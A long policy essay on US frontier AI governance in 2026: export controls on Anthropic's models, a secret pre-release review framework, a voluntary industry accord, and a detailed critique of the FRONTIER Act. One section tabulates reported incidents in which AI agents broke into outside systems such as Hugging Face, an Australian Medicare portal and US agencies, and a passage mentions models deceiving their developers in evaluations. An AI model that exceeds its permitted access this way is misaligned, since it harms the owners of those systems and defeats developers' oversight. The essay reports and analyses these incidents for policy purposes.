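Export controls usually work through public rules. Commerce's export-control bureau, BIS, lists an item and the destinations that need a licence, and every exporter has to comply. BIS can also privately tell a single company that it needs a licence for particular transactions. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that Commerce fairly regularly sends these "is-informed" letters to American chip exporters about specific customers, often as a first step towards a public restriction. The letter to Anthropic was much broader because it covered every foreigner in the world.

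Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that such letters do not need formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications. S&P Global (2026) reported that no interagency review took place in Anthropic's case. Commerce could therefore act without publishing a draft, getting another department's agreement or writing a rule that also bound Anthropic's competitors.

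The letter rested on two legal grounds, which the law firm Mayer Brown sets out in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One was a provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other was a regulation on items that might reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. The firm found the use of both novel:

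- Commerce had previously tried to control model weights, but never a model as such.
- Three BIS advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, treated remote use of cloud software as something other than an export if no technology or source code changed hands. Anthropic's customers used the models remotely.
- Congress was considering a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, to give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that BIS did not already have it.
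- The military-intelligence regulation concerns particular countries, but the licence requirement applied to foreigners from all of them.

Mayer Brown did accept that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the government some factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services.

### What a court could have reviewed

Companies normally challenge a federal agency under the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), which also requires notice and comment. The Export Control Reform Act's section on procedure, which appears in the U.S. Code as *Administrative procedure* (2024), exempts export-control decisions, with two exceptions, from the APA's rules on rulemaking, hearings and licences and from its chapter on judicial review. The President must notify two congressional committees before amending the export regulations. A letter to one company does not amend them, so the notification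 requirement probably does not apply to it.

A plaintiff can still argue that an agency acted *ultra vires*, or beyond its powers, but the standard is very demanding. The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., applied it in *Changji Esquel Textile Co. Ltd. v. Raimondo* (Katsas, 2022). The Commerce Department had put a spinning mill in Xinjiang on its export blacklist over forced labor. The mill argued that the provision creating the blacklist referred to threats such as weapons and terrorism and did not mention human rights.

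The mill lost. A plaintiff in such a case must show that Congress only implied the bar on review, that no other route to review exists, and that the agency plainly exceeded its powers by violating a "clear and mandatory" prohibition. An ordinary misreading of a statute is not enough. Katsas quoted an earlier description of such claims as "essentially a Hail Mary pass", and added that courts owe the executive extra deference on foreign affairs and national security. He also relied on a catch-all clause in the 2018 act, which lets the Secretary of Commerce take any other action necessary to carry out the act, unless the law otherwise prohibits it.

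Most of the objections to the Anthropic letter would have been hard to sustain under that standard. The old advisory opinions suggest that Commerce stretched its powers, but they are not a prohibition by Congress. The court gave no weight to a pending bill that the mill had also cited. It also doubted that an agency's breach of its own regulations could support an *ultra vires* claim, which weakens the argument about countries. *Loper Bright* probably would not help much either, because the Supreme Court based that decision on the APA's chapter on judicial review, which does not apply here. A constitutional claim, such as Bernstein's free-speech challenge to encryption licences, would not depend on the APA and might fare better.

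The only known plaintiff was a customer, the San Jose legal software company Legion LegalTech, which employed developers in Canada who lost access to the models. It sued in Washington on June 23, arguing among other things that the directive exceeded the government's statutory authority. Anthropic did not join the suit. Legion dropped the case after Commerce lifted the controls, according to the title of a Law360 article quoted in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). The legal theory behind the letter therefore remains untested, like the one behind the 2023 mandate, and Commerce could use it again.

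### OpenAI's launch and the unpublished framework

OpenAI received no known order. It showed officials its plans for GPT-5.6 and, at their request, limited the June 26 release to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. The group had about 20 members, according to The Next Web's *Silicon Valley backed Trump to kill AI regulation* (2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the limited release "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch. The administration reportedly gave its approval on July 8, and OpenAI launched the model broadly the next day.

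OpenAI could legally have refused the request, but that was hard to do so soon after Anthropic lost its two best products for two weeks. The two cases still differed legally, because Anthropic had received an order that a court could examine, while OpenAI had received only a request and had nothing to challenge.

The framework that the June order required from agencies was supposed to replace these improvised arrangements. On August 4, White House officials reviewed it with companies including Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic, but said they would not publish it. In Forlini (2026), *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to "secret, voluntary rules". The framework was still unpublished on October 13, when Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders did not know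 which models it covered or whether it restricted sharing them with foreign governments.

The public knows about the framework through people who attended the briefings. They told Axios (*Scoop*) that it applies to closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national-security risks, but does not clearly define either phrase. Government employees would have limited access to a model during the 30 days, in high-security environments with detailed logs. Several offices would share the review, and officials encouraged companies to submit models close to release instead of early versions.

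The framework excludes open models and states that nothing in it restricts them after release. This answers open-model developers' main objection to rules written for companies with closed models. But anyone can download and alter open models, and officials cannot recall them if a review finds a problem after release.

### The September order and accord

The executive order of September 29 concerns vocabulary and directs federal agencies to use "Super Intelligence" in official documents (Compton, 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*). The accord that Trump signed with company leaders the same day is separate and has no legal force, though he called it "morally binding".

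OpenAI's president and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the accord. They promised strong internal controls, an independent outside auditor to check whether the controls worked, and a board committee at each company to evaluate the auditors' reports. The accord suggests that "over time, it may make sense to codify these steps" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). Trump also planned a board of about ten people to oversee the arrangement (The Straits Times, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, 2026).

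As described, the accord sends the auditors' findings to the companies' own directors. If Larkfield's auditor discovered that an intruder had copied the company's model weights, the directors would learn of it, but no official would. Audits may well improve safety inside a company, but they can't replace a reporting rule unless someone outside the company receives the results.

Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Sacks wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, while Anthropic's Dario Amodei called the accord only "a start". By mid-October the White House and some of the companies had released another voluntary document, the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Londoño (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, considered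 it a positive step in many ways but thought it left other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

### Two critics of "de facto licensing"

The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, and Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute rarely want the same technology policy, but in 2026 both described the White House's program as de facto licensing.

Thierer objected to the June directive before he attacked the framework's secrecy in August. He told a reporter that the administration's priorities seemed to have shifted to "taking down Anthropic" and worried about the treatment of "politically unfavored actors" (R Street Institute's *Trump promised to bring order to AI oversight. That lasted 2 weeks* (2026)). He had little sympathy for the company's politics. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* quotes him as saying that Anthropic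 had "relentlessly raised the regulatory temperature" by inviting controls on frontier models, but that the directive still centralized control over advanced computing.

The Center for American Progress argued in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that no single step by the administration created a licensing regime but that the steps together did, because officials now set the standards, chose who got early access and decided when the public could use a model. As a hypothetical example of the danger, it said officials could secretly approve the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner before an election and refuse the Democratic National Committee.

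Both feared favoritism, with some reason. The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk in February, after the company refused to let the military use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance. The government reportedly had no plans to control other models with comparable hacking abilities, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the directive, as Lawfare noted. This does not prove retaliation, but retaliation can't be ruled out because the letter was secret and gave no reasons.

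Their remedies are further apart. Thierer mainly wants officials to have less control over models. Thierer (2025), in *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on “AI at a Crossroads*, had already asked Congress for "a clear national policy framework" so that the country could win "the computational revolution". The Center for American Progress accepted that the action against Mythos "may have been legitimate" and would let officials keep some control under supervision. It wants Congress to impose requirements on frontier models and perhaps give the president a temporary power to restrict one. It would attach mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a congressional override to any restriction, whatever law the president used.

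Others on the free-market side have moved towards the center's position on procedure. In *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI Might Be Worse*, Londoño (2026) still opposed an approval process for AI models like the Food and Drug Administration's for drugs. But he argued that a drug regulator at least has to decide on technical grounds, and that a process set up by Congress would give public reasons and allow appeals. Anthropic had only private negotiations. Paul Lekas of the Software and Information Industry Association, a trade group, saw "a real need for a formal process", and anonymous executives told Politico that the improvised system was worse than anything President Biden had proposed.

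The administration's June order explicitly disclaims licensing. Kessler defended the directive to Congress, saying that it "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own assessment of the risk, and that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security". *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president also promoted working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Among the critics, Dean Ball, who had worked on AI policy in the Trump White House and was about to join OpenAI, called the government's concern "100 percent legitimate" but thought that officials were probably overreacting.

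Kessler weakened this defense in the same hearing. Representative Ami Bera, a California Democrat, asked how the government could get the next developer to come forward voluntarily. Kessler answered that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the path in the June order. That is close to what the critics allege. Anthropic faced an actual licence requirement for 18 days. Since then developers have been free to decline a review, but the government has told them it could restrict their models if they do.

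### Who learned of the agent incidents

While the White House was arranging to examine models before release, AI agents were already getting into other organizations' systems. No federal AI law required developers to report this, so the incidents are a fair test of what companies disclose voluntarily.

| Incident | When it happened | Who learned of it, and when | Duty to report |
|---|---|---|---|
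| OpenAI agents take over a German wiki | Spring 2026 | European Commission, on an undisclosed date | EU AI Act, if "serious" |
| OpenAI agents visit the RubyGems software registry | May | The public, in September, from independent researchers | EU AI Act, if "serious" |
| OpenAI agent breaches an Australian Medicare data portal | June | Australian government, in September | No known AI-specific duty to tell Australia |
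| OpenAI agents attack Hugging Face | July | OpenAI, from Hugging Face; then the public and the Commission | Disputed in the EU; none in California |

The Medicare breach is the clearest failure, because the Australian government did not hear about it for about three months. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". The delay alone does not prove that OpenAI withheld what it knew. It may not have noticed the breach, as in the Hugging Face case, and a duty to report cannot help until someone notices.

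Existing laws would not have helped Australia much more. The incident fell below SB 53's threshold, and SB 53 and the AI Act require developers to report to officials in California and the EU, respectively. A developer can therefore meet all its legal duties at home without telling the country whose records its agent opened. An AI law could fix this with one sentence requiring the developer to notify the owner of the affected system, wherever it is.

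The disclosure record on the Hugging Face attack is better. After OpenAI disclosed the attack, Anthropic checked its own tests and reported three similar cases, and later a fourth. Anthropic's paper *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the models' instructions described a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Publicity seems to have prompted much of this openness. According to Semafor, OpenAI reported two more breaches on August 4, hours after the White House briefing. In September, Nextgov reported that OpenAI's agents had also accessed data at the Census Bureau and the Securities and Exchange Commission and tried to hack an Education Department website.

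By mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases, most from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). Voluntary disclosure produced more information than SB 53 would have compelled, but much of it came too late to warn anyone. The companies also chose which events to include, so outsiders can't tell how complete the list is.

The reviews under the June order could not have filled this gap. They begin at most 30 days before a developer shares a model with trusted partners, and officials asked for versions close to release. The attack on Hugging Face came from a test of experimental models. No known part of the framework requires a developer to report an incident at any stage.

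### When a voluntary scheme is milder than a mandate

The 2024 draft of the AI mandate would have required Larkfield to email BIS each quarter and answer its questions. Under the voluntary 2026 program, Larkfield would hand over the model itself, wait up to 30 days and let officials help choose its first customers. Whether a scheme is voluntary is therefore a poor guide to how much it burdens a company.

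A voluntary scheme is milder than a mandate if companies can refuse without consequences. Companies treated the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act as voluntary in this sense. Its terms were public, and most participants left the main federal channel without any known penalty. A voluntary scheme can also start sooner than a mandate and is easier to adjust, which is useful while officials are still learning what to ask for.

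That changes when officials hold another power over the company and no statute limits how they may use it. A mandate has to state who must report, what they must report and by when, and a company can refuse anything beyond that. In an informal program, officials can ask for more, and can ask different companies for different things. A company that agrees will have trouble convincing a judge that officials forced it to. Criticism also becomes risky. An adviser to several frontier developers told Politico in June that industry representatives seemed to be "walking on eggshells" because they feared that pressing the White House for clarity might lead to export controls on them.

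Congress could remedy this without making review compulsory. It could keep testing voluntary, require agencies to publish the terms, and forbid them to restrict a model because its developer refused testing. It would also have to let courts enforce that prohibition, which the June order expressly does not do. Congress could also require a short report on serious incidents. After the November elections, *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (Londoño, 2026) pointed out that any such bill would need the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

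## The FRONTIER Act, clause by clause

The White House reviews had no statutory basis, but a House bill would put federal reporting duties into law. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced it on July 23, 2026 as H.R. 9925, the Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting Act, or FRONTIER Act. A developer would have to report the theft of a model's weights within 72 hours, even if nobody had been hurt. The bill would also displace state reporting laws and let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model. Those two provisions are the most likely targets of an overreach challenge, but the reporting sections also have gaps, mainly in confidentiality.

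### From discussion draft to bill

On June 4, 2026, Obernolte and Trahan published the Great American AI Act, a 269-page draft according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Besides frontier models, it covered AI education, layoffs, fraud and research, and it would have renewed the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act until 2035. The sponsors wanted comments before formally introducing it, according to *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026). In an op-ed quoted in DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), the two wrote that AI policy "can only be built to last if it's written by both parties".

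Seven weeks later they introduced one part of the draft as a separate bill, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists six sponsors, three from each party. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan published a *Section-by-Section Summary* for the draft and another *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) for the bill, and the two differ considerably.

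| | June draft | July bill |
|---|---|---|
| "Large" developer | Over $500 million in revenue | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending, over three years |
| Incident reports | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours, and 24 hours to the police if people are in imminent danger |
| Licensed outside verifiers | For all large developers | For "very large" developers only |
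| Office in charge | CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing center, with $100 million a year | A new Under Secretary of Commerce, with no budget specified |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Reinstatement and double back pay | None |
| Emergency suspension of a model | None | Yes |
| State laws displaced | Those specifically targeting AI model development, for three years | Those on three subjects, with no end date |

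The missing budget could matter a great deal because the Under Secretary would have to complete three sets of regulations within 180 days of enactment. The bill's only fees would pay for keeping a register of developers. CISA missed a much longer deadline for its incident-reporting rule.

### Both tests for a large developer

The bill sorts companies into three tiers. A frontier developer is one that has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting any later fine-tuning. The higher tiers add two tests of size, AI spending and gross revenue, measured over the previous 36 months. A "large" developer has spent at least $1 billion and earned more than $50 million, and a "very large" one has spent at least $10 billion and earned more than $5 billion. These are the results for five imaginary companies that have all trained a frontier model:

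| AI spending over three years | Revenue over three years | Tier |
|---|---|---|
| $3 billion | $20 million | Frontier developer |
| $900 million | $8 billion | Frontier developer |
| $3 billion | $60 million | Large |
| $12 billion | $4 billion | Large |
| $12 billion | $6 billion | Very large |

The first company passes only the spending test, so it does not count as large. It must still report critical safety incidents and publish a report on each new model. But it doesn't need a published safety framework, a yearly audit or a filing with the Under Secretary, and it doesn't have to send quarterly summaries of the risks from models it uses internally. California's revenue test leaves the same gap for laboratories that rely on investors' money. The bill's much lower revenue threshold narrows the gap, and dropping the revenue test for the quarterly summaries would close it.

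The tests otherwise answer the charge that the act is too broad. Fifty million dollars over three years is about $17 million a year, so almost any company with a billion-dollar research budget and a product on sale will meet the tests, while universities and startups will fall far short of the spending threshold. Rep. Jay Obernolte's office argues in a statement that tying coverage to research investment "avoids one-size-fits-all mandates" and spares smaller innovators "unnecessary federal red tape".

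The definition of an affiliate should be fixed. A developer must add its affiliates' revenue and spending to its own, so that a large technology company can't avoid the Act by putting its laboratory in a small subsidiary. But the definition mentions only control "through an intermediary". A parent that owns the laboratory directly has no intermediary, so its lawyers could argue that its revenue doesn't count. Most statutes avoid this problem by covering both direct and indirect control.

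### Thresholds that officials can only raise

The bill requires notice and comment for every regulation issued under it, which removes one ground of attack. BIS chose to use that procedure for its 2024 draft, and Commerce avoided it in its letters to Anthropic.

The Under Secretary may raise the thresholds for computation, revenue and spending, but may not lower them. Officials must review them at least every two years and publish their reasons, and a change takes effect no sooner than 180 days after publication. A company below the thresholds today would therefore come under the law only if it grew or Congress changed the law. This should reassure critics who fear that a narrow rule will be extended to more companies.

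Dangerous models will gradually fall outside the law as developers learn to build them with less computation. Suppose the computation needed for a given level of ability halves every year. A model that takes 2×10²⁶ operations now would take 5×10²⁵ in two years, half the threshold, and its developer would have no duties at all. The bill requires officials to consider "advances in algorithmic and hardware efficiency" when they set the thresholds. Better algorithms are a reason to lower the computation threshold, but officials have no power to do that.

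An administration that disliked the reports could also misuse the power to raise thresholds. If the Under Secretary set the computation threshold at 10³⁵ operations, no company would have to report, much as no American company has had to report its owners since the Treasury exempted domestic companies from the Corporate Transparency Act. The FRONTIER Act gives a court a clearer standard for reviewing such a decision than that Act does. Each threshold must be at the level "best calculated" to cover the models and developers that present catastrophic risk, and a threshold that covered nobody would be hard to defend on that standard. State attorneys general who had been receiving the reports might also be able to show the injury needed to sue. A cap on increases, such as one doubling every two years unless Congress votes to allow more, would be simpler to enforce.

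The clause granting the power mistakenly cites lettered subsections of the definitions, such as "subsection (l) of section 2", when the definitions are numbered. Each letter's place in the alphabet matches the number of the right definition, so a judge would probably work out what Congress meant. It would still be foolish to enact a reporting law that a company could challenge over its cross-references.

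### What a developer would report

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) borrows much of its reporting section from California and New York but restores what those states removed. It classifies any unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, or any loss of control of the model, as a critical safety incident, even if no one is hurt.

The 72 hours begin when the developer "learns facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred. Suppose Larkfield's security staff notice an odd data transfer on Monday morning and find on Tuesday at noon that it contained model weights. The report is due by noon on Friday. It must give the date, the reason the event qualifies and whether it involved internal use of the model. The Under Secretary can require more by regulation, but would have to publish the extra questions and take comments on them. This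 is an improvement on the open-ended questionnaires in the 2024 draft.

The bill's weak term is "loss of control," which it does not define. The July attack on Hugging Face would almost certainly qualify. An agent that ignores an instruction inside a sealed test might qualify too, since the exception for evaluations applies only to models that deceive their developers. Short reports on the 80 or more losses of control that California alleges at OpenAI would not much burden a company of that size, but a company that must guess which of 800 odd incidents count will either report far too many to the office or report none. Limiting the term to cases where a model reaches an outside system, or escapes the limits its developer set and acts on them, would give both sides a usable rule.

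Large developers would also send the Under Secretary a summary of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models at least every three months, unless they agree with the Under Secretary on another schedule. The public documents raise the same compelled-speech questions as California's law, and these would be slightly more serious because a regulator would set minimum requirements for the frameworks. The bill is milder than California's law on honesty. It punishes false statements in particular documents, including the reports on new models, but has no general ban on misleading the public about catastrophic risk.

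A violation can carry a penalty of up to $1 million, and each day counts as a separate violation. If Larkfield filed its report ten days late, it could owe $10 million. California's maximum is $1 million per violation. The FRONTIER Act's penalty is meaningful for a large company, but it could ruin the first company in the table above, which has $20 million in revenue and the same deadline.

### Who could read the reports

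Developers may redact their publications to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security or their methods of preventing risk. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, keep the removed material for at least five years, and send the Under Secretary the unredacted version. Outsiders can therefore see that something is missing, and the Under Secretary can check whether the stated reason is true.

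Section 5 exempts outside verifiers' assessments, along with their summaries and supporting materials, from FOIA. The exemption covers only what the Under Secretary receives "pursuant to this section", and incident reports and quarterly risk summaries arrive under section 4. The Act provides a confidential channel for those reports and summaries and instructs that access be limited to staff with a need to know, but it does not exempt them from FOIA.

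An official who received a request for Larkfield's report would have to rely on FOIA's general exemption for confidential business information. That exemption would probably protect most of the report, though perhaps only after a dispute over each paragraph. Even the exemption in section 5 may be badly drafted, because since 2009 a new law has had to cite a particular paragraph of FOIA to create this kind of exemption, and the bill cites only FOIA as a whole.

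State attorneys general may opt in to receive the incident reports and the quarterly summaries. They can then sue for penalties or an injunction, provided they notify the federal Attorney General, whose own suit takes precedence. This makes it harder for an indifferent administration to leave the law unenforced. But dozens of offices could then hold a description of how someone broke into Larkfield, and a spy could get it from whichever office is least careful. CIRCIA exempts its reports from state public-records laws, but this bill requires no such exemption.

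The bill has no use limitation either. Larkfield's report of a theft could become evidence in a penalty case or a state suit under ordinary consumer law, or support an emergency order against Larkfield's own model. The bill also doesn't require the company to remove users' personal information before it reports, which the 2015 cybersecurity act does require. Congress wrote all the missing protections into CIRCIA in 2022, and the sponsors could copy them into section 4 without weakening any duty to report.

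### The filing that a developer needs to operate

Starting one year after enactment, a large developer "may not develop, deploy, or operate a frontier model" unless it has a current disclosure statement on file and has paid a fee. The statement names the company, its offices, its contacts and its main owners. For a private company, the main owners are everyone who holds 5 percent or more, or who did in the past five years. The company must renew the statement every year, and sooner if the facts change.

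This clause is closer to a register than a licence, although a limited-government critic will read its opening words as a licence. The Under Secretary receives the statement and has no power to refuse it, so Larkfield could file and start training on the same day. The penalty for operating without a statement is $10,000 a day. Forgetting to file for a month would therefore cost $300,000, far less than the penalty for reporting a theft ten days late.

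The wording is still a mistake because it lets an official who dislikes a company dispute whether its list of past investors is complete and then claim that its models are operating unlawfully. It also invites comparison with encryption, where the government resolved its constitutional problem by requiring only notice rather than permission. Writing "A large developer shall file" instead would obtain the same information, enforced by the same daily fine.

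### Licensed verifiers and assessments on demand

Each very large developer must hire an independent verification organization, a private assessor that the Under Secretary licenses. The developer itself does not need a licence. The assessor sees unredacted records and judges whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. It reports to the developer and the Under Secretary at least every six months, and the developer has 14 days to explain how it will act on any recommendations.

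This goes well beyond reporting. Weighing a model's benefits against a small chance of mass death involves values as much as measurement, so two competent assessors could disagree. The bill does not directly punish a developer that rejects the advice, but an assessor that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must refer the matter to the Secretary within 72 hours.

The Under Secretary can also order an extra assessment at any time to check earlier findings, to see whether the developer has corrected a problem, or to monitor a significant change in risk. The bill doesn't limit the number of extra assessments or specify who pays for them or how a developer could object. An official could use repeated assessments to punish a company that had criticized the administration, and each one would look reasonable by itself. Requiring written reasons and capping extra assessments at, say, two a year unless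 there is a new incident would preserve the useful part of the power.

Developers choose and hire their assessors, which tends to make the assessors lenient. But an assessor can lose its licence if a model it verified proves inadequate, unless it had identified the flaw and recommended a fix. This gives it a reason to record every conceivable problem. Assessors are immune from most lawsuits over a catastrophe.

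### Emergency orders

Section 8 lets the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". This power covers every frontier developer, including those too small to face the filing and audit requirements. Violating an order can cost $10 million a day, and a willful violation can bring ten years in prison.

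The order comes in two stages. Suppose the Secretary serves Larkfield with a provisional order on March 1, based on a preliminary judgment.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| March 1 | Provisional order takes effect |
| March 4 | Larkfield requests a hearing (it had until March 11) |
| April 3 | Last day for the Secretary to hold the hearing and decide |
| April 8 | Secretary issues a final order, with a written finding |
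| April 10 | Day the provisional order would have lapsed without one |
| July 7 | Final order lapses unless the Secretary makes a new finding |

If Larkfield had not asked for a hearing, the provisional order could have lasted 45 days. The Secretary normally has to give notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but may skip this if the danger is too imminent. At the hearing, the Secretary must present the evidence and bears the burden of justifying the order. Congress receives a copy of each order within three days.

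These limits are real, and Anthropic had none of them in June. Under section 8, a federal court in Washington can set aside an arbitrary final order, and that claim is far easier to win than the *ultra vires* challenge available against export controls. The section is also the only means by which any federal official, including the President, may restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. A developer can sue to stop any other attempt, but customers such as Legion LegalTech cannot sue under that provision.

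The protections have two large weaknesses. First, courts cannot review a provisional order until a final one replaces it, which in the example is 38 days after Larkfield shut down its model. If the Secretary lets the first order lapse, a judge may never consider whether it was justified. Commerce's controls on Anthropic lasted 18 days, so under this bill they could have ended before any court could review them. Second, the bill preserves claims that the section itself is unconstitutional but is less clear about claims that a particular order violates free speech. If an order stopped someone from publishing code or weights, a wait of up to 45 days for a judge would raise the prior-restraint problem from the encryption cases.

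The trigger is also looser than it sounds. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material one. The harm itself may therefore be years away, as long as the risk of it is present or impending. A Secretary could say that many capable models already present a foreseeable risk of helping with a cyberattack next year. Requiring that the harm itself be likely within a short time would make the power match its name.

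A company might find it hard to argue that Congress had not clearly authorized such an order, so the major questions doctrine would be little help. Its better arguments would concern the facts and the Constitution. Commerce could try to avoid section 8 by giving a different reason for restricting a model, such as the risk that foreign spies might use it. If it did not mention catastrophe, it could claim that the exclusivity clause did not apply.

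### Preemption without an end date

Article VI of the Constitution makes federal law supreme, so Congress can displace state laws on subjects it has power to regulate. Section 9 of the July bill displaces state laws on fewer subjects than the June draft did, but permanently. States could not impose "new substantive obligations" on developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits, or incident reporting. They could still enforce general laws, protect children, regulate businesses that use AI, and set terms for their own purchases.

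The summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office lists California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as the section's targets. The bill's text is less clear, because California could argue that duties in force since January 2026 are not "new". A court might well side with the sponsors, since the section also bars states from enforcing such laws. But Congress could prevent years of argument by naming the three statutes in the bill itself.

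The timing is a worse problem because Section 9 has no delayed starting date, so it would presumably override the state laws on the day of enactment. The Under Secretary would then have 180 days to set up the channel for incident reports, and large developers would have a year to publish their frameworks. If the bill became law on March 1, 2027 and officials took all 180 days, a developer whose weights were stolen that spring might not have to tell any American AI regulator until the end of August. If officials missed the deadline, as CISA did, the gap would continue. Adding one sentence to the bill could let states enforce their laws until the matching federal duty begins.

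Because the preemption has no expiry date, states also lose the June draft's assurance that they could legislate again if Congress's version failed. The reporting duties don't expire either, which is the safer choice given what happened to the chemical security rules, but that isn't a reason to make the preemption permanent too. If the preemption ended after five years unless Congress renewed it, the federal reports would continue either way, and states would have some leverage over how well officials ran the program.

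### Objections and the sponsors' replies

The June draft drew opposition from several directions. Chip Roy, a conservative Republican from Texas, called its preemption a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner. Tech Times reported that House Democrats rejected the draft within hours and that labor unions and consumer advocates also opposed it. Roll Call quoted a safety group's complaint that the draft did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI". Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) noted that the White House had been skeptical of any approach that put strict requirements on companies.

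The July bill addresses some of these criticisms better than others. Consumer advocates got an explicit guarantee that states can apply consumer-protection and civil-rights laws to businesses that use AI. Safety groups got faster incident reports and the emergency power. Nat Purser of AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes outside audits of AI companies, had worried about the draft but called the revision the "strongest" AI safety proposal to date in a statement carried by Capitol Releases. Purser praised the narrower preemption but still wanted improvements.

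Roy's objection still stands, because a conservative who thinks states should govern themselves will not care much that Congress has displaced three kinds of law instead of ten. State officials have a similar complaint. Forty attorneys general opposed a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws in 2025, and they may see a permanent ban on a few subjects as a smaller version of the same thing. The sponsors offer state officials the reports and the right to sue under federal law, which is a gain for most states because they have no frontier law. But California and New York would give up their own laws, and California's officials now want to go further than this bill does.

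Industry objects mainly to the burden, and the sponsors respond that the bill would make the rules uniform. In the release from Obernolte's office, Representative Scott Peters, a California Democrat, called the bill "targeted" and contrasted its uniform standards with different rules in fifty states. A single federal report would clearly be less work for a company that already reports to California and New York. But uniformity doesn't answer the objection to verifiers and emergency orders, which no state now imposes, so the largest companies would be replacing three light laws with a much more demanding one.

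### Stricter proposals and the charge of regulatory capture

In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would create a testing program in the Department of Energy for models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Developers would have to take part and hand over materials such as code, training data and weights on request. A company that did not comply could not release its model and would face fines of at least $1 million a day. The program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

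That condition on release makes the Hawley–Blumenthal bill much closer to licensing than the FRONTIER Act's filing is. It would also give a government office access to copies of the most valuable models, so a thief could look for several in one place, a risk that theft reports don't create. The seven-year limit is a sensible concession for so strong a power, and the FRONTIER Act's sponsors could add a similar limit to section 8.

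Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed legislation of his own in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). He wants mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the laboratories and a government power to block risky training. He also wants companies to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause. Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) that David Sacks, who advises President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture".

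Regulatory capture happens when regulated companies shape a rule for their own benefit, often by making it too expensive for smaller rivals to comply. Sacks has reason to be suspicious whenever an industry leader asks for regulation. An established company can spread the cost of lawyers and evaluators over a large revenue, and officials who need technical help tend to get it from the companies they supervise. If the government had to decide whose training run was too risky, the firms that helped design the test would start with an advantage.

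The charge of capture fits some proposals much better than others. The FRONTIER Act's heaviest duties fall on companies that have spent at least $10 billion, so if the burden were serious, startups below the thresholds would gain on their larger rivals. Telling the government about a theft gives Larkfield no advantage over anyone. Capture is a greater danger in the verification system, where a few approved assessors will depend on a few rich customers. The bill requires conflict-of-interest rules and a yearly report from the Government Accountability Office on whether the assessors are independent. The power to block training that Amodei proposes would need stronger safeguards than these, since stopping one company directly helps its competitors. Anthropic would itself be subject to that power, which counts in his favor but doesn't settle how officials would use it.

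### Where the bill stands

The House referred the FRONTIER Act to its Energy and Commerce Committee and its Science, Space, and Technology Committee the day it was introduced. LegiScan still listed it as pending there in early September, and Saxena found later that month that no AI bill from the summer had reached the floor. There is no known vote by the full House since then.

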